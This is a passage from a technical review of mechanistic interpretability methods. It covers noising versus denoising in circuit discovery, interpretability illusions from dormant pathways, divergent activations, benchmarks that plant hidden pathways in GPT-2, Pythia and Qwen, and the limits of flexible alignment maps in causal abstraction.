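Using noising and denoising together reveals more than using either alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added denoising to three automated circuit-finding methods that normally rely on noising. When two routes are redundant, a noising search that tests edges one at a time discards the first route and keeps the second, so the order of testing determines which one appears in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found with both methods damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits included more of the redundant routes. Faithfulness was about the same for both kinds of circuit, so measuring it alone would not have shown the improvement.

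The comparison also helps establish how components combine. Chen and colleagues classified edges that only denoising found as "or" connections, edges that only noising found as "and" connections, and edges that both found as additive. In the indirect-object circuit, the "or" connections almost always joined heads with the same role to a later component, while the "and" connections usually joined heads with different roles. The classification requires both searches to return about the same number of edges. If one returns many more, some additive edges will be misclassified.

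Patching several components together can reveal redundancy that patching them one at a time does not. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives an example from a task in which GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one. Patching one MLP lowered the score by 0.374, patching another lowered it by 0.517, and patching both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The excess indicates that the two MLPs' functions overlap. A joint effect smaller than the sum may instead mean that one component feeds into the other, as with the induction and S-inhibition heads.

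One way to avoid testing every set of components is to remove those already found and test the rest again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. When *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* repeated this, the noising effect of backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Its interaction score had been only −0.07, and the effects of three backups with more negative scores barely changed. A negative interaction is therefore a reason to test a head in a group but does not identify a backup. Mueller points out that removing components and retesting works better for preemption than for overdetermination, where there may be no first component to remove.

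Reporting the interaction for single components takes little extra computation. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so a study that already uses noising needs only one more run per component and pair of inputs. Studies should report the spread as well as the average, since for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the pure effect varied between sentences by more than its average size. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value during a swap, so that simple rescaling doesn't look like a backup.

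If these tests reveal a second route, the researcher can add B to the high-level graph and change the rule from Y = A to Y = (A or B). The researcher can then test the new rule with interchange interventions on A alone, B alone and both together.

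## Checking for pathways that the intervention itself switches on

Some pathways, unlike backup components, are inactive on every ordinary input until a swap activates them. If such a pathway produces the output that the high-level graph predicts, the swap counts as a success and raises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Take a network that outputs its input x, which is either 1 or −1. A bypass carries x around a certain site, as the residual stream would. The site has two neurons. Neuron a always equals x, but nothing downstream uses it. Neuron d is 0 on every input, but it would affect the output if it were anything else:

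output = x + 2d

Suppose a researcher proposes that the site holds x and that the output depends on it. The site's activation (a, d) is (−1, 0) on the base input x = −1 and (1, 0) on the source input x = 1. Under the proposed graph, replacing the base activation with the source activation should change the output from −1 to 1.

| Swap | Site after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0) | −1 |
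| a alone | (1, 0) | −1 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| both neurons | (1, 0) | −1 |
| along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last swap has an effect, and the effect is exactly as predicted. This swap replaces the activation's component along (1, 1), as DAS does when it assigns one rotated coordinate to a variable. The rotated coordinates here are (a + d)/√2 and (a − d)/√2, which are equal on every ordinary input because d is always 0. The swap takes the first from the source and the second from the base, so they differ, and rotating back sets d to 1.

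Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the direction of a is causally disconnected, because no change along it reaches the output. The direction of d is dormant, because it stays constant on ordinary inputs but could change the output. Swapping along a direction v of length 1 gives

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

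If v combines the two directions, the disconnected one produces the difference in brackets and the dormant one produces the effect on the output. On this network, the diagonal has an IIA of 100 per cent.

### An MLP that the circuit bypasses

An MLP is a likely place for such a pair of directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons per token, and an output matrix converts their activations into 768 numbers for the residual stream. The matrix's nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, and changing the activations within it doesn't change the MLP's output.

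Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object sentences. In this task, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in this MLP for the name's position, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

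The effect of a swap was measured as the percentage by which it lowered the logit difference. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

| Swap | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0% |
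| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the nullspace part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. Both results match the two-neuron example. In contrast, the direction in the residual stream works about as well without the part that does not affect the name movers.

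The researchers then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore seems to depend on where the MLP sits rather than on what it learned. Some combination of an MLP's neurons will track almost any signal in the stream, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one the name movers use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such a direction in any MLP between two components that communicate through the stream. They demonstrated such directions on only two tasks, so how common they are remains a matter of argument.

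The same reasoning explains why they recommend running DAS on the residual stream. Everything that earlier components contribute to a token's stream passes through the point of the swap, so the signal can't bypass it.

Their other task was recalling facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP to change the model's answer from one city to the other. The directions succeeded, but removing the nullspace part eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP did almost nothing. The difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part and only 0.4 with the rest.

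This matters for fact-editing methods such as ROME, which makes a small change to an MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The 2023 paper approximated ROME's edits by interventions on a single direction, and the two matched closely in layers 20 to 35. Without the nullspace part, the approximations scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is not evidence that the layer stores the fact.

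### The dispute over the word "illusion"

The example with two neurons has another reading. Since 2d equals (a + d) − (a − d), one can write the network as

output = (a + d) − (a − d) + x.

On ordinary inputs, each bracket equals x, so the network computes x − x + x. The diagonal swap changes only the first bracket, but swapping both neurons changes both brackets, and the changes cancel. On this reading, the site does hold x, in two copies with opposite effects.

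In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for these to exclude directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that lies partly in the nullspace may therefore still correctly describe where a variable is.

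They also argue that the nullspace test can reject a correct direction. They treat a, d and the bypass as three neurons in one layer, with output weights (0, 2, 1). Both sides agree that the bypass neuron carries x. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping that neuron gives an output of 5. Removing its nullspace part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this vector gives only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect. The diagonal, which is supposed to be the illusion, keeps 40 per cent of its effect under the same test.

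These figures depend on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. The original experiments rescaled it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect for the bypass neuron, but it does the same for the diagonal, because the output is a single number and depends on only one direction. The test separates them correctly if one treats a and d as the MLP and the third neuron as the residual stream. Removing the nullspace part of the diagonal then leaves only d, which has no effect when swapped, while the bypass neuron has no nullspace part to remove. The test's result therefore depends on how one has already grouped the neurons into units.

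Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the small network, a rotation makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they argue that attention heads and MLPs do different enough work to be treated separately.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything, because it is tiny for a model that answers 91.6 per cent of the sentences correctly. The logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper argues that several components share the signal, so three with an effect of this size would together reliably change the model's answer.

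The reply's experiments support that answer. DAS reached an IIA of 70 per cent on the residual stream after layer 8, but 0 per cent on each individual attention head in that layer. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads, scored below 20 per cent when tested together. A near-zero score for a single head or MLP is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

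The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it supports only the trivial graph "return the source's answer" and would probably fail on other facts. The conference version says that the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply.)

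Both sides accept the measurements and the direction in the residual stream. They disagree about whether the layer-8 MLP plays no part in the task or makes two contributions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because random weights produce the same effect and near-exact cancellation in so many MLPs would be surprising. They concede that they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle the matter. To test a high-level graph, we only need to know whether the model's answer normally depends on a name position held in the MLP. If it did, swapping the whole MLP between sentences that differ only in name order should change the answer, but it doesn't.

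### Activations that no input produces

The activation (0, 1) in the first example never occurs on an ordinary input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions often produce such activations, which they call divergent.

Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside a region of any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

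The researchers also measured how far three methods move activations from their natural distribution in trained models. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features. They tested the third method, Boundless DAS, in the setting of the Alpaca study. All three moved activations further than one would expect from ordinary variation.

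Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that a claim is about. Changes in a nullspace are one case. Another arises when later layers use only the sign of a value, so that replacing 5 with 2 can create a combination that never occurs naturally and still leave the output unchanged. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines the claim. In their example, four numbers feed three units:

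u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B activation should change the answer to A.

| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
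| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through u3, which no natural activation switches on. Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), undoes this success because all three units are 0 there. The second patch has the same nearest point, so the correction also undoes its success, which went through a normal unit.

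A divergent activation can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and change it in another. In an extended version of this network, the first patch still gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, when that value is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network gives C only when the context value exceeds 1. Ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context.

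As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. A small weight on this term reduced divergence in the Alpaca setting without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this term alone cut the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent with or without this change. Directions with less divergence also transferred better to classes outside the training set. But the term reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the researchers say they have no general method for telling the two apart.

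### Planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway, so there is no way to check a method that claims to detect them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by building hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They used two tasks. In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" rather than "she". In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". A planted unit takes a weighted sum of a later MLP's inputs at the final token and stays at 0 until that sum passes a threshold:

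unit = max(0, u · z − t)

Here z is the MLP's input, u is the unit's direction and t is the threshold. They set t above the highest value that u · z reaches on any benchmark prompt, so every unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers do not change. Each configuration has 24 units, and the four kinds differ in where the signal goes:

- silent pathways have new neurons that write straight to the output
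- hijack pathways drive one existing neuron
- distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons
- in-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons, but keep each within the range it has on ordinary prompts

Half of the units in each configuration respond when a swap overshoots in a direction where activations normally vary, and the other half respond only when it overshoots in a direction where activations hardly vary.

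The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-vector swaps, mean-difference patching and several forms of DAS. The researchers repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the intervention had originally produced the predicted answer and the answer flipped in the repeat, they labelled the intervention a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance at the site and clamping downstream

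An obvious way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Two standard measures are the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which means that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. This is probably because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Two other measures at the site did better in some settings and worse than chance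 in others.

The researchers' own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the site:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range at the final token on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2 per cent of values.
2. Repeat the patched run, but clamp every neuron to this range, layer by layer.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears.

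HPC = max(0, lead before clamping − lead after clamping) / typical lead on ordinary prompts

For example, a swap might give "she" a lead of 4 logits, which clamping reduces to 1. If the typical lead is 3, then HPC is 1. Divergence in a nullspace never reaches the later neurons, so its HPC is 0.

The table compares HPC with distance from the fitted surface, using AUROC among successful interventions. The ranges cover silent, hijack and distributed pathways. The last two columns are for in-range pathways, and the final column shows a variant that first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations.

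| Model and task | Distance | HPC | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
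| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores in the second column are high partly because of how the test is set up. A silent unit's natural range is 0, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Hijack and distributed pathways also push individual neurons out of range, which is what HPC detects. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as an upper bound. A stricter version that silences only neurons that are almost never active scored between 0.51 and 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because the neurons these pathways drive are often active anyway.

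Results from a single configuration are also unreliable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

The DAS loss does not favour the model's own mechanism over a shortcut. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The next table gives the share of successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

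| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | about 100% |

On the gender task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions worked mainly through planted routes. Under IIA, all of them would have counted as support for the graph. The agreement task has a stronger natural signal, and DAS mostly used it in GPT-2, but planted routes had a larger share in the bigger models.

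Restricted DAS excludes from its search the 32 directions in which the site's activations vary most, along with the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. If the variable lies within those directions, the restricted search should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

The planted routes are deliberately strong. A typical unit shifts the logit difference by about 3 for an overshoot of one standard deviation. These shares therefore show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often such shortcuts exist.

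In GPT-2, it helped to add a training-loss penalty for directions that pushed later MLP activations away from natural ones. On the gender task, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways.

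### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to models without planted pathways. They flagged a successful intervention if clamping removed more than a typical lead. They flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful whole-vector swaps, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in the main comparison for Qwen2.5-7B.

A wider search let restricted DAS use every direction except two: the most variable one and the one that ordinary DAS had found. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. The simplest explanation is that the model's own signal extends beyond the two excluded directions, so success under such a restriction does not by itself show that there is a hidden pathway.

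Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes exceeded the threshold with one direction excluded in this way, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded, about 30 per cent in each case. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from swaps at the final token after layer 20, where ordinary DAS had only 2 such cases in 808 successes. They involved neurons that are normally active but had moved outside their usual range.

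These are only candidates for naturally occurring hidden pathways. Nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to check, and clamping may exaggerate its importance if later layers respond to the clamp, as they do in self-repair. The candidates also come from a search that deliberately excluded the most likely directions, so the 30 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary DAS.

The low rates elsewhere are also limited as evidence, because the same threshold can miss pathways that keep neurons within their range. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when they stayed within it.

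An in-range pathway depends on a combination of values that never occurs naturally, even though each value occurs naturally on its own. The backup route in Y = M or (A xor B) is an example, because clamping A and B to their individual ranges would still allow the unnatural combination A = 1, B = 0. Projecting activations onto nearby natural ones can remove such combinations, which is why projection raised scores for both Pythia models and for Qwen2.5-7B on agreement. On Qwen2.5-7B's gender task, none of the methods detected in-range pathways reliably, and the problem remains unsolved. HPC also misses any pathway that runs only through attention heads or other tokens, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token.

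## Choosing how flexible the mapping may be

The alignment map determines which activations a swap can produce. With a more flexible map, swaps can produce more activations, including some that send the network through a hidden pathway, so more high-level graphs pass.

### Four kinds of map

Every alignment map must be reversible, so that the researcher can turn the swapped coordinates back into an activation. The general definition of causal abstraction says little else about the map. Researchers use four kinds:

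| Map | What it does before the swap | What it assumes about storage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned | picks out whole neurons | each variable has neurons of its own |
| Rotation | turns the axes, keeping lengths and angles | variables occupy directions at right angles to one another |
| General linear | also stretches and slants the axes | variables occupy directions at any angle |
| Non-linear | applies any reversible function | variables may take any form |

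The step from rotations to general linear maps looks small, but it matters later. If the researcher swaps one coordinate, every linear map changes the activation in the same way:

h_patched = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) w

The swap reads the difference between the two runs along r and writes it along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same unit vector. A general linear map requires only that r · w = 1, so it can read along one direction and write mostly along another. It can also amplify what it reads, because w may be long.

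Each view of storage has some evidence behind it. Single neurons sometimes have a clear meaning, and DAS has located variables spread over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists findings that count against simple linear storage, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle and recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The circle is a weak counterexample because it lies in a plane, and a rotation can align that plane with two coordinates, which can then be swapped together. The recurrent networks are a clearer exception. Networks apply non-linear functions at every layer, so there is no reason in principle why everything they store should be linear.

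### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

If some variables are stored non-linearly, the obvious step is to allow non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without further restrictions this makes the test empty. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention in the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

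- **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

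These assumptions are mild. The researchers proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random real-valued weights, and found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced matching activations. The third can fail because some language models cannot produce certain tokens, but this seems rare.

To illustrate the construction, suppose the three-number adding network adds x1 and x2 first, but a researcher proposes the false graph S = x2 + x3, output = x1 + S. In a layer with two neurons, the map gives the activation for input (1, 2, 3) the coordinates (1, 1) and the activation for input (4, 5, 9) the coordinates (2, 2), so either coordinate alone identifies which of the two inputs was used. The first coordinate stands for S.

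| Coordinates | How they arise | Activation the map returns | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | ordinary run on (1, 2, 3) | the original one | 6 |
| (2, 2) | ordinary run on (4, 5, 9) | the original one | 18 |
| (2, 1) | S from (4, 5, 9) swapped into (1, 2, 3) | any unused one that leads to 15 | 15 |
| (1, 2) | S from (1, 2, 3) swapped into (4, 5, 9) | any unused one that leads to 9 | 9 |

No input produces (2, 1) or (1, 2), so the researcher can choose which activations the map assigns to them. The false graph predicts 1 + 14 = 15 and 4 + 5 = 9, so the researcher chooses activations that lead to those answers. There are always enough activations, because uncountably many lead to each answer and the inputs and swaps need only countably many. Each combination gets its own activation, so the swap can still be identified from activations in later layers, and the researcher can repeat the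 construction there for later variables.

The false graph now has an IIA of 100%. But the map contains the graph's answers, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output.

Philosophers had met a similar problem earlier. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. One reply was to require that the causal relations among the system's parts match too, which is roughly the requirement that causal abstraction makes precise. The theorem shows that this requirement is also too weak if the map may define the parts in any way at all.

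### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks whose size they could vary, and compared them with rotations and neuron-aligned maps.

They began with the equality task from the original DAS study, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was over 99 per cent accurate. With rotations, IIA for the two graphs based on comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might have taken that drop as evidence about where the network stores these variables. With a ten-layer non-linear map, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still achieved an IIA above 80 per cent.

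The graph that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50 per cent under every map, apparently because of the map's limited size. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples, instead of 1.28 million, reached over 99 per cent on those 1,000.

The next experiment used the indirect-object task and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The graph had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned this task in training. Yet with a non-linear map at the middle layer, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The two smaller models were harder to align after training than before it, possibly because their activations had become less varied.

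A random model does not meet the theorem's fifth assumption because it cannot reliably output the right name. But IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can compute the answer from the two inputs and return an activation that makes the model output it. A high IIA for a model that fails the task is therefore a sign that the map is computing the answer.

The same paper also tests networks whose algorithms are known. Let p, q and r each represent whether two vectors match. A network can compute "(p and q) or (q and r)" directly or through the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)". The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first formula in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second formula. With neuron-aligned and linear maps, the true graph scored a perfect IIA in both networks, while the false one scored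 about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that restricted maps can distinguish two graphs that unrestricted maps cannot. It is less informative about ordinary networks, because the researchers had built the variables into particular neurons, so a linear map was bound to fit the true graph. If a network stored the same values non-linearly, a linear map might have fit neither graph.

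### No principled place to stop

A researcher could try to choose a map between these extremes, one that can find variables the network stores non-linearly but cannot compute variables the network lacks. IIA is not enough to identify such a map. Suppose IIA is 70 per cent with a rotation and 100 per cent with a non-linear map. The network may store the variable non-linearly, or the non-linear map may be computing the missing part itself, and either would produce the same two scores.

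In networks that learned the p, q and r task without a built-in algorithm, the linear IIA of the first formula rose in the last two layers during training and then fell, while the non-linear IIA remained nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have encoded this formula simply at first and non-linearly later. But the networks could also have abandoned the formula. The non-linear IIA would probably have looked the same in that case, since non-linear maps often scored above 80 per cent on random networks.

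The training history of Pythia-410M gives informal support for simple maps. The model begins to learn the indirect-object task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the random initialisation. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the rotation's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers were inclined to conclude that the rotation measures what the model has learned, but they could not turn this into a formal argument. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

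Researchers had already had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can memorise the quantity it predicts or compute it from the input, so its accuracy does not show that the network represents that quantity in a usable form. Proposed remedies included subtracting the accuracy a probe can reach by memorising, plotting accuracy against complexity, and penalising probes that need long descriptions. These methods show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but researchers never agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how flexible the mapping may be, using linear maps when there is reason to expect the network to store the information linearly.

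### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the theorem but still allows false variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe parasite features, in which a map joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into classes and one that steers the output. The swap reads along the first and writes along the second, so the class appears to control the output even if the network never connects the two directions.

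They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions:

- **Discrimination.** Along some direction d, every activation from one class lies above δ_disc and every activation from the other lies below −δ_disc.
- **Steering.** Along some direction s, a value above δ_steer makes the network give the output that goes with the first class, and a value below −δ_steer makes it give the output that goes with the second.
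- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 · δ_disc)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance along s between an ordinary activation and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest size of any ordinary activation along s, and "spread" is the largest difference along d within a class. The inequality allows a swap between classes to cross the steering threshold while a swap within a class does not.

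Imagine an adding network with two numbers at some site. The first, c, is between 0.9 and 1.1 if the ones digits require a carry and between −1.1 and −0.9 if they do not, but nothing later uses it. The second, s, varies between −0.3 and 0.3 for other reasons. Later layers add correctly by another route. If s rises above 1, however, they carry a one regardless of the digits, and if it falls below −1, they never carry. Reading along c and writing along (1, 1) gives:

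| Base | Source | c in base, source | s before | s after | Output | Graph predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1, −1 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | −1, 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 39 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 25 | 1, 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 91 | 91 |

Every swap succeeds, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the site holds the carry but wrongly conclude that later layers use it.

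A rotation is safer here because it cannot amplify. If the researcher swaps along the diagonal instead, s falls only to −0.95 in the first row and the answer remains 91. But if c were about 2 and −2 rather than 1 and −1, the same rotation would lower s to −1.95 and the swap would succeed. The researchers' theorem for rotations therefore requires a wider separation between the classes, δ_disc > max + δ_steer, and a limit on the variation within each class.

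Parasite features closely resemble the dormant pathways in the previous section, but their separating direction may carry information that the network uses for something else, and their steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A check for unusual activations may therefore miss them.

### A rule that no speaker follows

To test whether trained models meet these conditions, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In Pythia-1B, they trained maps at the last token of the subject on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs.

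Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the whole activation, applied a linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and swapped one of these. Swapping gender this way strongly affected the number of the verb, measured as the change in log-odds between the two verb forms. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the extended map, which multiplies the odds by about 17, and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did at least as well, scoring 2.53 against 2.46 for the extended map, so restricting the map to rotations does not prevent the effect in practice.

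This particular rule would mislead nobody, because the model's ordinary outputs already contradict the graph. Without any intervention, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with a singular verb. The theorem has the same limit. In its proof, a swap within a class does not change the output, and this agrees with the graph only if the network's ordinary answers do. A parasite feature is dangerous when the graph predicts every ordinary answer correctly.

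### The carry variable in Llama

Two-digit addition, one of the tasks in the MIB benchmark, is such a case. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of these problems correctly, but DAS with rotations had largely failed to locate the carry. With the extended map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could reliably control the carry on held-out problems, most successfully at layer 20. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Llama has a carry variable that DAS had missed because rotations were too rigid.

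They gave three reasons to doubt it. First, they retrained the map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by a number other than ten. For every number from 1 to 9, at least 96.6 per cent of swaps succeeded. A real carry should change the answer by ten, and no account of addition explains why it could also change the answer by seven.

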